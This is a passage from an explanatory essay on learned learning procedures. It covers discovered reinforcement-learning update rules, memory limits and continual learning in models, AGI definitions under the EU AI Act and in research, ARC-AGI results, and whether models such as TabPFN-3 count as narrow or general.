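reward of the A2C agent − reward of the learned rule's agent.

A high score means that an agent can learn the task but does not yet learn it well with the current rule, so GROOVE uses such grids more often. Jackson and colleagues trained GROOVE and LPG only on grids and compared them on 57 Atari games. GROOVE had the higher average score on 39 and LPG on 17, with one tie. Both scored well below the best human-designed algorithms.

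### From toy grids to 103 games

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a stronger rule, DiscoRL, in *Nature* (*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). According to the project's web page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), they replaced the toy environments with complex games and trained a large population of agents in parallel. They discovered one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, on those games and two further collections.

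| Update rule | Environments used for discovery | New environments used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| LPG | 15 toy environments | Atari |
| GROOVE | Random grids | Atari |
| Disco57 | Atari | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen, DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

The new environments differ greatly from one another. ProcGen is a set of simple games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30 is a set of tasks in 3D worlds. Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a long dungeon adventure, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes.

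Oh, Kemaev and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or roughly matched the best existing algorithms on several demanding benchmarks. It also performed well in environments with very different observations and actions, and when it trained much larger networks on more data than during discovery. Discovery in more numerous, varied and complex environments produced a stronger rule. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), Disco103 matched or surpassed comparable human-designed methods on Atari, ProcGen and Crafter. Only the Crafter result tests transfer, because Disco103's outer training included Atari and ProcGen.

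Even the 103 games don't cover every kind of problem. For instance, an agent's teammates may also be learning, so the right response to them keeps changing. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* describes this as a serious challenge for rules discovered with one agent at a time.

It is also uncertain whether discovering an update rule requires games made by people. *GREMLIN* (2026) describes an attempt to use DiscoRL's method with 16 environments generated by random neural networks, as other researchers have used random programs to train sequence models. It remains unclear whether longer training on such environments would produce a competitive rule.

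### Why an update rule can transfer further

LPG can move from grids to Atari partly because it never receives the agent's observations or the identity of its actions. Rewards and action probabilities have the same form in a grid as in a video game, so the rule cannot come to depend on what the grids look like. In a memory-based agent, the same weights determine both how it learns and how it acts. AdA, for example, has inputs that include XLand's images and an encoding of its goals, and its outputs control a character in XLand. It cannot play an Atari game without changes to the network and more training.

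The two kinds of learner also differ in how much time they have to learn. RL² and AdA have to succeed within a few attempts, so outer training favours strong assumptions about the environment, like those of Fang and Rajan's transformers. An update rule operates over a network's entire training run, so it can rely on weaker assumptions. The two coin learners showed the same trade-off.

LPG also relies heavily on gradient descent, which changes the new network's weights to fit LPG's targets. MetaBFM likewise uses least squares to go beyond its training objectives. In both cases, part of the system's generality comes from a method that people designed.

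DiscoRL transfers more widely than AdA but learns more slowly. AdA can learn an XLand task in minutes with the network it already has, whereas DiscoRL has to train a new network for each new game. Like AlphaZero's chess player, that network is good at its own game, while the ability to learn other games remains in the update rule.

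## How memory and fixed weights limit learning at run time

Most of the learners in the earlier experiments, including AdA, store what they learn in their activations, so the size and lifetime of this memory limit what they can learn.

### Where a learner stores what it has learned

Each attention layer of a transformer stores two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*, for every token in its input. To process the current token, the layer compares it with all the stored keys and combines the values whose keys match best. This memory grows with the input, so new material doesn't overwrite old. But the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the input's length.

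A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, has a state of fixed size, which it rewrites at each step. Each step takes the same amount of computation however long the input is, but the network has to fit everything it will need later into that state.

A third kind of memory is a small network whose weights change while the model reads. In the simplest version this network is a matrix M. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, then takes a step of gradient descent that brings Mk closer to v:

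M ← M − η (Mk − v) kᵀ,

where η is the step size. If η is 1 and k has length one, the new matrix returns exactly v for this key. But the step also changes what M returns for an earlier key k′, by an amount proportional to k·k′, so similar keys overwrite each other's values. At most d keys can be at right angles to one another in d dimensions, so a d × d matrix can hold only d arbitrary pairs without interference.

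Kirsch and colleagues tested whether the size of a learner's *state*, meaning all the memory it can use for its next prediction, limits how well it learns. They trained several architectures on scrambled images and varied each one's state size. Besides the transformer, they describe an LSTM, an LSTM with a matrix as its memory, and a version of VSML without its built-in symmetries. State size predicted performance better than the number of weights did, and architectures with the same state size learned about equally well even with very different numbers of weights.

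After 100 examples, a transformer with the default settings has stored about 200,000 numbers, while the LSTM in the main test had a state of about 500 numbers. Based on the reported dimensions, both networks had between three and four million weights. The LSTM labelled only 25% of new digits correctly, compared with the transformer's 74%. It scored 59% on the dataset of ten random points, which the transformer recalled perfectly. However, larger LSTMs were harder to train, so a small memory may not be the only reason for the LSTM's poor results.

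When gradient descent trains an ordinary network, the weights are the state, and they can absorb information from millions of examples. Kirsch and colleagues trained their transformer on sequences of only 100 examples. Longer sequences improved its accuracy, but in 2022 the researchers considered millions of examples out of reach for such learners. Later designs have raised this limit, and TabPFN-3 accepts a million rows.

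*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of memory in language models trained from scratch. The models had to retrieve information hidden in long texts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the target was a long random identifier, and when it was one item hidden among several similar ones.

| Model | Memory | Identifier, 4,000 tokens | Identifier, 16,000 tokens | One of several items, 16,000 tokens |
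|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Keys and values for every token | 78.0 | 40.8 | 61.4 |
| RWKV-7 | Fixed-size state | 63.8 | 5.8 | 9.6 |
| Titans | Small network that changes as it reads | 74.2 | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Hope | Several such networks, changing at different rates | 73.2 | 24.8 | 14.8 |

The transformer's advantage was greatest on long texts, as one would expect if the other models had run out of room. But a large state is useful only if the model can find the right part of it. The transformer also got worse as the text grew, although it still had every token in memory. On an easier test, retrieving a simple passkey from 16,000 tokens, it scored 79.8%, while the other three models scored almost 100%.

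### Reading as a temporary change to the weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved that reading a context has the same effect on a transformer's output as a particular change to its weights.

Each block of a transformer consists of an attention layer followed by an ordinary network, whose first step is to multiply its input by a matrix W. Let a be the attention layer's output for a query on its own, and a + δ its output for the same query with the context. The context therefore changes the result of the multiplication from Wa to W(a + δ). Removing the context and adding the following matrix to W gives the same result:

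ΔW = (Wδ) aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Since aᵀa equals ‖a‖², multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ. Therefore (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). For example, suppose a is (1, 1), the context changes it to (3, 1), and W has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). Multiplying W by (3, 1) gives (5, 1). The formula gives a ΔW with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and multiplying W + ΔW by the original (1, 1) also gives (5, 1).

The matrix ΔW has *rank one*, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. Dherin and colleagues prove that it is the smallest change to W that produces the required result. They extend the theorem to stacks of blocks, where the change also includes an added vector. In a ten-layer transformer, the output with the context differed by about a millionth from the output with the altered weights instead.

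The computer never calculates ΔW, and W is unchanged once the context is gone. The formula also depends on the query, through both a and δ, so a context doesn't correspond to one updated model that could answer every query. Dherin and colleagues did find a single change to W that approximated the effect of a context on many queries. They fitted it to up to 100 queries in a one-layer transformer, and it worked well on new ones.

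A rank-one change is always enough to turn one result into any other, so the low rank doesn't mean that the model has learned only a little. The equivalence holds for any prompt, even in a network with random weights, so it can't explain why trained transformers learn so well from examples.

Dherin and colleagues also write the successive changes as gradient descent, with one step per token. They acknowledge that this is partly a matter of algebra, because any series of additions to W can be written that way. Their experiment on linear functions is better evidence. They compared the implied changes with those from fine-tuning the weights on the same examples, and found that both reduced the test error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. They also prove that, for a simplified form of attention with specially chosen weights, reading the examples amounts to exactly one step of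 gradient descent on the squared error. A transformer can therefore carry out this learning method, but the proof doesn't establish that large language models do.

The theorem weakens the idea that learning in activations is fundamentally different from learning in weights. For any one query, context can have the same effect as a weight change, but it can't make that effect last.

### When earlier examples get in the way

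Even while the context lasts, one part of it can interfere with another. Rød, Streit and colleagues (*When Context Sticks*, 2026) trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions of two inputs. They then gave the models up to 20 examples of a linear function, followed by up to 20 of a quadratic one, and asked them to predict another value of the quadratic function.

When no linear examples came first, the error was almost always close to zero after more than two quadratic examples. Starting with linear examples generally raised the error, and more of them raised it further. Additional quadratic examples lowered it again, but each one helped less than the last. The same pattern appeared when quadratic examples came first and the query was linear.

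Recovery also depended on outer training. Models trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones adapted fastest when a sequence switched from a linear to a quadratic function. They did much worse on the reverse switch, so part of their advantage came from having forgotten linear functions. Models trained on a random mixture throughout recovered least.

None of the training sequences switched from one function to another. An ideal learner trained on them would give no prior weight to a switch and would keep fitting a single function to all the examples. Some of this interference may therefore come from the training data rather than from a limit on memory, and training on sequences that do switch might reduce it.

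Language models can show a similar effect even when the examples don't conflict. Rød and colleagues describe an experiment by Coleman and colleagues in which Vicuna-13B, a 2023 model, answered questions about short stories perfectly when each story had its own context. When eight stories shared one context, its accuracy fell to about 75%. Summarising the earlier stories didn't prevent the decline, but removing the oldest ones kept accuracy stable.

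### Notes that outlast the context

An AI agent can keep what it has learned by writing it to a file and reading it back. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such methods help agents with *continual learning*, which means improving over a series of tasks while keeping what is useful from earlier ones. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. Tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that remembers these conventions needs fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

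To separate learning from existing ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system both with its history and from a fresh start on every question. They measured

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 0.2 without its history and 0.4 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%. The table gives the average gain over six kinds of work, including software engineering, poker and sales forecasting.

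| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Notes written by the model | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Coding agent that condenses its history | 23.9% | 14.6% | – |
| Automatic retrieval of memories (Mem0) | – | 20.2% | – |
| Playbook updated after each task (ACE) | – | 8.6% | – |

All of these systems learned something, but the best achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Keeping the whole history usually worked at least as well as a dedicated memory system. ACE cost more than three times as much to run as GPT-5.4 with its whole history, and achieved less than half the gain. The margins of error are several points, so the order of the best methods is uncertain.

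An agent that keeps notes must decide what to write down before it knows what it will need. Asawa and colleagues found that memory systems also introduced false generalisations and preserved outdated beliefs. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 with notes was the best at carrying knowledge over to a changed environment, although it adapted less well to new information. Each series in the test had only tens of tasks, which favoured keeping the whole history. An agent that worked for months would exceed its context and have to condense or discard some of its history.

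A longer context doesn't always help. In a benchmark by Epoch AI, an agent plays the start of the same game ten times. When its context reaches a set limit, software condenses it, and the agent can keep specific details only by writing them in its notes. Epoch AI found that only Anthropic's Claude Fable models benefited significantly from a limit above 250,000 tokens.

### Weights that keep changing

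A system can also store new knowledge in its weights. In *test-time training*, a model adjusts some of its weights using the input it receives at run time, as in the matrix memory described earlier. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) points out that this counts towards continual learning only if the system keeps the useful changes for later tasks. If it resets them after each input, they are another form of temporary memory.

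If a network keeps the changes to its weights, training on new material can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers reported this problem in 1989 and called it *catastrophic interference*. The faster a system updates all its weights, the faster it both adapts and forgets.

Behrouz and colleagues' design, Hope, contains networks that update at different intervals. The fast ones adapt to recent material, while the slow ones keep information for longer and can help restore what the fast ones have lost.

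To test for forgetting, Behrouz and colleagues had models learn to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, into English from material in the input. An ordinary in-context learner could do this when it learned each language separately, but when it learned one after the other, its performance fell almost to the level it reached from outer training alone. The version of Hope with three additional levels of memory almost matched the ordinary learner's results from learning the languages separately, and versions with fewer levels did worse. Hope also outperformed ordinary in-context learning and two methods designed to prevent forgetting on three tests in which new categories of text arrived over time.

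This is good evidence that several speeds of learning reduce forgetting, though learning two languages in sequence is a short test compared with years of use. Changing weights at run time doesn't guarantee better predictions. Among models with 760 million weights, an earlier test-time training design had a perplexity of 24.2 on Wikipedia text, almost the same as a transformer's, while Hope did better at 18.7.

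Companies also retrain models after release by more conventional means. Inc. Russia reports that the startup Trajectory offers a platform that collects feedback on an open model's work and automatically retrains the model on it. Harvey, a customer, uses the platform to teach models to analyse contracts. This retraining runs the outer training algorithm again, so the improvement doesn't come only from the model's learned procedure.

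### Whether a learner that forgets can be general

Many people regard this forgetting as a serious obstacle to general AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that developers can't automate even a single job by training in a fixed set of skills beforehand, because the job requires judgement and skills that people acquire while doing it, and these differ between people and from day to day. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. Behrouz and colleagues compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones.

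One reply is that the forgetting comes from how people use the model. If they save the context and load it again, the same model can recompute the same activations and continue where it stopped. In Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), the statistician Mark Girolami likewise attributes the lack of continual learning mainly to how people design and deploy AI systems, rather than to a fundamental limit of the architecture. He has a commercial interest in this view because he co-founded a company that sells software to fill the gap. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly argues that models already have vast knowledge in their weights and a large working memory, and lack only a connection between them. It suggests that methods for updating the weights may soon provide one.

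These replies answer the claim that a model with a learned procedure must forget. How many tasks a learner can learn is also different from how long it remembers them. Someone with amnesia, for example, can still work out an unfamiliar puzzle. But memory also limits what a learner can learn, because some skills require more experience than a context can hold, and others build on skills learned earlier. Contexts also have to be reloaded. Each time Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's model returned to a language, for instance, it would have to process up to a million bytes again or load the stored results.

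Current agents can retain some experience across a series of professional tasks, but not reliably. *Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on 120 series of five assignments. Each series is based on one job, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The agents can save memories and reusable skills, but their weights stay fixed. In October 2026 the best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure.

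Across 17 systems, feedback and the second attempt raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points. That gain may not reflect lasting learning, because an agent can correct one assignment without remembering anything useful for the next. The low pass rates don't necessarily indicate poor memory either, since an agent may remember everything from earlier assignments and still fail one because it is difficult.

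## Whether such a model is narrow or general under the main definitions

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by two criteria. The first is whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do.

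The choice of definition can change whether a model with a learned procedure counts as narrow or general. TabPFN-3, for example, can do almost nothing until it receives a labelled table, but it can then predict the density of a crystal or whether a borrower will repay a loan. The choice hardly matters for a chess engine, because it can neither do nor learn anything except chess.

### Legal definitions

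The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that supply "general-purpose AI models". Under Article 3(63), such a model displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many other systems. The definition mentions training on large amounts of data but doesn't require it. According to Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, the definition should be based on a model's functional characteristics. Narrow training data therefore doesn't exclude a model that can do enough different things.

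The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this definition. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. In the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the only changes to the Act's list of definitions concern safety components and company size. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows Article 3(63) unchanged.

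"Significant generality" is vague, so the European Commission issued guidelines with a simpler test. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. That amount of computation is typical for a model with a billion weights trained on a large dataset. A model that passes the test may still lack generality, and a smaller one may have it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

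California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Unlike the EU definition, this one requires broad training data. The word "adaptable" seems to cover tasks the model has yet to learn. The law's main duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than Evo2 or TabPFN-3 needed.

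### Definitions based on learning

In 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler argued that the usual definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. An AI system can use a skill without learning anything further, as a chess engine does. He later added that language models do the reverse, learning a great deal without acting or pursuing goals. Under his distinction, a description of a system must cover both its ability to learn and its competence, but the distinction doesn't determine whether the system is narrow or general.

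Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that only learning is evidence of intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, since nobody is born knowing the game, so we can infer that the person could learn other things. The inference fails for a program, because its developers can "buy" any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks. In outline, each task contributes

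skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are the system's existing knowledge relevant to the task, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond that experience. If two systems reach the same skill on the same task, but one needed ten times as much prior knowledge and experience, its contribution is a tenth as large.

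Chollet also warns against confusing the process that acquires skills with what it produces. He regards a chess program as a product of its developers' intelligence. The distinction is less clear for a model that has learned a learning procedure. TabPFN-3 is a product of Prior Labs' outer training, but it also acquires skills at run time, so Chollet's measure applies to it directly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also judge generality by how much a system learns. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, they treat it as a matter of degree, with a system being more general if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments. They rank AlphaGo's algorithms above Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because versions of those algorithms also mastered chess and Atari games. This ranking applies to the outer algorithm, not to any single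 trained player.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they can't formalize their definition because they have no way to quantify environments. Counting tasks doesn't solve the problem. AdA's simulated world contains more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, while there are about 10⁶⁰ ways to label 200 rows of a table with two classes. But nearly all of those labellings have no pattern, so the larger number doesn't make a model that learns from tables more general than AdA.

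Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the word "general". They argue that people are specialised animals who can't see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is poor at chess compared with a computer. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis have objected that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. They propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* as a better goal. A system with this kind of intelligence could learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and to do useful things that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

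Part of their case against generality rests on the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no learner is better than any other on average over all possible problems. Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 256 strings of eight bits, and every such rule is equally likely. A learner that has seen 255 of the answers can still only guess the last one, because two rules remain and they assign it different values. The theorem proves that every learner needs assumptions, but it gives equal weight to every rule, and almost all of those rules have no pattern. Solomonoff induction avoids the problem by favouring simple sources, and it eventually learns every computable one. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a useful learner's assumptions have to be narrow.

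Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy can't spread it over infinitely many tasks, since each would get almost none. This is a good argument about a system that has to learn every task separately, but Kirsch and colleagues' transformer used one procedure for a seemingly unlimited number of scrambled-image tasks, without dividing its weights among them. Limited resources restrict how well a system performs more directly than how many tasks it can learn. Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that specialists do better on their own tasks is stronger. For example, the three-coin learner beats the all-biases learner on the coins it was trained for.

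### What the ARC-AGI tests have found

Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure learning efficiency. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of simple games without instructions, so the system also has to explore, discover the goal and plan. All three versions are designed to limit the advantage of prior knowledge. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, says in *ARC-AGI Series* that the puzzles require only ideas that people have at birth or acquire very early.

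Scores on the games depend on how many actions a system takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level as

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore earns a quarter of the credit. At launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. This is a demanding standard, and OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Human testers had solved all 135 environments, while the best AI model scored 0.37%.

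By November several models had reached almost the maximum score. The table gives some of the percentages in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.4 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
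| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |

Memory accounts for part of the rise. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, a version of GPT-6, scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. Astra scored 99.9% when software also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. These scores therefore measure a model together with its memory system. Even Astra's lower score is far above any model's score in the spring.

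With the better memory, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. Astra also invented a compact notation for tracking objects, rules and plans in each game. This is hard to reconcile with the view in Chollet's textbook that a language model can only retrieve stored programs. Astra may have built its understanding of each game from familiar parts, but it had to discover by experiment how those parts fitted together.

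The result doesn't establish that Astra matches people on Chollet's full definition, because the score counts only actions, which measure experience. It doesn't count computation or what the model learned in training, and nobody knows how much of that training resembled these games. Outside help can matter a lot. In an earlier experiment, according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar environment with software designed for it by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

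ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI. Its definition requires a system to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and the games cover only a small range of skills. The games also have deterministic rules and fixed goals, unlike most real problems. But the organisation regards the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet took a similar view when the test appeared, expecting any rapid rise in scores to represent real progress towards AGI.

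### Four systems compared

The table applies the definitions to a trained chess engine, TabPFN-3, Evo2 and GPT-6.2. Drexler's distinction has two rows, one for competence and one for learning.

| Definition | Chess engine | TabPFN-3 | Evo2 | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(63) | Not general-purpose | Disputed | Disputed | General-purpose |
| Commission's test | Fails | Fails | Enough computation, wrong kind of output | Passes |
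| California's foundation model | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Competence | Superhuman at chess | Almost none without a labelled table | High on DNA | High in many fields |
| Learning at run time | None | Wide range of tables | Some, even outside biology | Wide range |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills (Chollet) | None | Disputed | Low outside biology | High on ARC-AGI-3, otherwise disputed |
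| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | No | No, but adaptable within tables | No | Disputed |
| Generality by degrees | Lowest | Intermediate | Intermediate, order with TabPFN-3 disputed | Highest |

Whether TabPFN-3 is a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act depends on what counts as one task. If predicting a patient's recovery and predicting a crystal's density are distinct tasks, TabPFN-3 competently performs a wide range of tasks. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes such models as deployable for various purposes, and people have used TabPFN in more than 200 published applications. But all these predictions can also be seen as a single task, filling in a column. The Act's *Recital 99* gives large generative models as the typical case because they produce content flexibly, while TabPFN-3 produces only categories and numbers. It also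 becomes competent only after a user supplies labelled rows, and Article 3(63) does not specify whether competence acquired this way counts. A regulator who followed the Commission's test would probably exclude it.

**Evo2 under the AI Act.** A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token. For the largest Evo2 model, which has 40 billion weights and was trained on at least a trillion nucleotides, this gives more than 2 × 10²³ operations, so it passes the first half of the Commission's test. It fails the second half because it generates DNA instead of language, images or video. One could still argue that it is general-purpose, since estimating the effects of mutations, recognising promoters and generating new sequences are different tasks. Its ability to learn rules about bit strings adds little to that argument, because 41% accuracy is hardly competent. The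 question may be irrelevant to Evo2, because the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

Under California's definition, TabPFN-3 is clearly adaptable, but its training data can be called broad or narrow. Its synthetic tables contain a great variety of relationships between columns but no facts about any real subject. Evo2's training data cover many species but only one kind of molecule. The requirement that developers design a model for generality of output is the hardest for either to meet, because Evo2 can output only nucleotides and TabPFN-3 only values for one column.

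TabPFN-3 predicted the impact sensitivity of explosives better than its rivals from only about 500 compounds, so it needed little experience. It is harder to decide whether it also had little prior knowledge. Its outer training included nothing about explosives, but it did include millions of examples of how columns in a table can be related. Chollet's formula for learning efficiency counts only the part of this knowledge that helps with the new table, and nobody has measured that part. Even a very high efficiency score would apply only to problems that fit in a table.

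**GPT-6.2 and Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence.** Frontier models already surpass most people in several important fields. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6.2's predecessor scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. But Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence requires being able to learn to outperform people at *anything* important, including work that takes months to master. In the October test of workplace assignments, the best agent passed fewer than half, even with feedback. That agent used a different model, so the result doesn't settle what GPT-6.2 can learn. However, nobody has yet shown that any model meets this standard.

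TabPFN-3 learns far more accurately than Evo2, but Evo2 can produce a whole sequence as its answer. Many problems can be converted from one format to the other, which reduces this difference in format. For example, a rule that maps eight bits to eight bits could become eight tables, each with one output bit as its target, and a table's numbers could be written as nucleotides. Until researchers test both models on the same converted problems, nobody can say which can learn more.

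### The argument that such a model is narrow

TabPFN-3 applies the same fixed function to every table it is given and returns the missing values in the target column. A new table is a new input to this function, much as a new pair of numbers is a new input to a calculator, and we don't call a calculator general because it can add numbers its makers never thought of.

Theory and experiment both support this argument. Even an ideally trained learner is limited by its prior, which its makers fix when they choose the training data. TabPFN could not have learned to cluster without new outer training. ARC Prize reserves the term AGI for systems that adapt to problems their developers didn't anticipate. TabPFN's use on tables about explosives doesn't meet that standard, because Prior Labs anticipated tables, though not that subject.

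But the same description fits every learner. With its weights fixed, GPT-6.2 also applies one function to whatever text it receives. People's senses accept only certain inputs, and their brains learn some things much more easily than others. If a prior and an input format were enough to make a system narrow, every system would be narrow, and the word would no longer distinguish TabPFN-3 from a chess engine.

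A wide input format doesn't make a model general either. Cowsik and colleagues' self-play learner accepts any sequence of bytes, yet it predicts text poorly. Real networks can also learn some tasks that the prior excludes, as Goddard and colleagues' transformers did with tasks on the far side of the sphere.

The argument succeeds as a comparison. TabPFN-3 is narrower than GPT-6.2 because its prior and format exclude far more of the tasks people care about. But it is much less narrow than a chess engine, which can't learn from labelled examples.

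### The argument that such a model is general

Chollet cites an old description of AI, based on computer scientist John McCarthy's views, as making machines do tasks they have never seen and were not prepared for. TabPFN-3 fits this description fairly well, because it learns about patients or explosives only from the rows it receives. Evo2 also fits it when it works out rules about bit strings. Human generality comes from learning too. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that our ancestors never had to build a skyscraper or a moon rocket, so evolution can't have given us those skills directly.

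A *nearest-neighbour* program, which a programmer can write in a few lines, shows what is wrong with this argument. It stores every labelled example it receives and gives each new input the label of the most similar stored example. It needs no outer training, and it can learn to classify patients, crystals, handwritten digits or anything else that people can describe with numbers, although its maker supplied none of these tasks.

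In one respect, the nearest-neighbour program has an even wider reach than TabPFN-3. If several neighbours vote on each label, and the number of voters grows with the number of examples but more slowly, a classical theorem guarantees that the error rate approaches the lowest any method could achieve, whatever fixed source the labelled data come from. TabPFN-3 has no such guarantee. If learning unfamiliar tasks were enough for generality, this program would be among the most general systems ever written, yet hardly anyone would call it a general intelligence.

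The program learns inefficiently. Suppose that inputs are strings of 20 bits and the label is 1 whenever a string contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any single bit changes the label, so the strings closest to a new one always have the opposite label. Even after seeing a random half of all 1,048,576 strings, the program would be right only about half the time, because it would recall the strings it had stored and get almost all the others wrong. A learner that assumed the label depended on whether some group of the bits contained an odd number of 1s could identify the group from 20 well-chosen examples.

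Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate a similar difference with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere. A nearest-neighbour program is an extreme case of Alice's approach.

TabPFN-3 lies somewhere between them. Its weighted average of known labels resembles a vote among neighbours, but it computes a measure of similarity for each table, whereas a nearest-neighbour program always uses the same one.

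Someone who calls TabPFN-3 general could therefore add that a general learner must be efficient as well as accept many tasks. But efficiency alone isn't enough, because the three-coin learner is efficient, but only on its own three coins. A sensible definition has to require efficiency over a wide range of tasks, and under that definition TabPFN-3's restriction to tables counts against it.

### The argument for describing each property separately

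These examples show that competence, reach and learning efficiency can vary independently. AlphaZero's chess player is highly competent but has no reach. The nearest-neighbour program has very wide reach, no competence before it sees examples, and poor efficiency on many problems. The three-coin learner is efficient over a tiny range. A single word can't convey all three properties, and people who disagree about whether TabPFN-3 is general may be referring to different ones.

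One could object that the distinction matters only for artificial examples, since different mental abilities tend to go together in people and seem to do so in the best language models. GPT-6.2 is broadly competent, learns in many subjects, and solves unfamiliar games efficiently. Refusing to call it general, or to call a chess engine narrow, would be pedantic. The claim that no model is narrow or general without qualification is therefore too strong.

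Between those extremes, however, even a language model can be strong in one of the properties and weak in another. Inkling 2 Small scores almost as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the two ARC-AGI tests that supply examples, but on the one that requires exploration it scores 2.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.4%. The two may have been tested with different memory systems, but a threefold improvement like the one OpenAI measured would still leave Inkling 2 Small below 8%. Someone who judged it only on the first two tests would greatly overestimate what it can learn by experiment.

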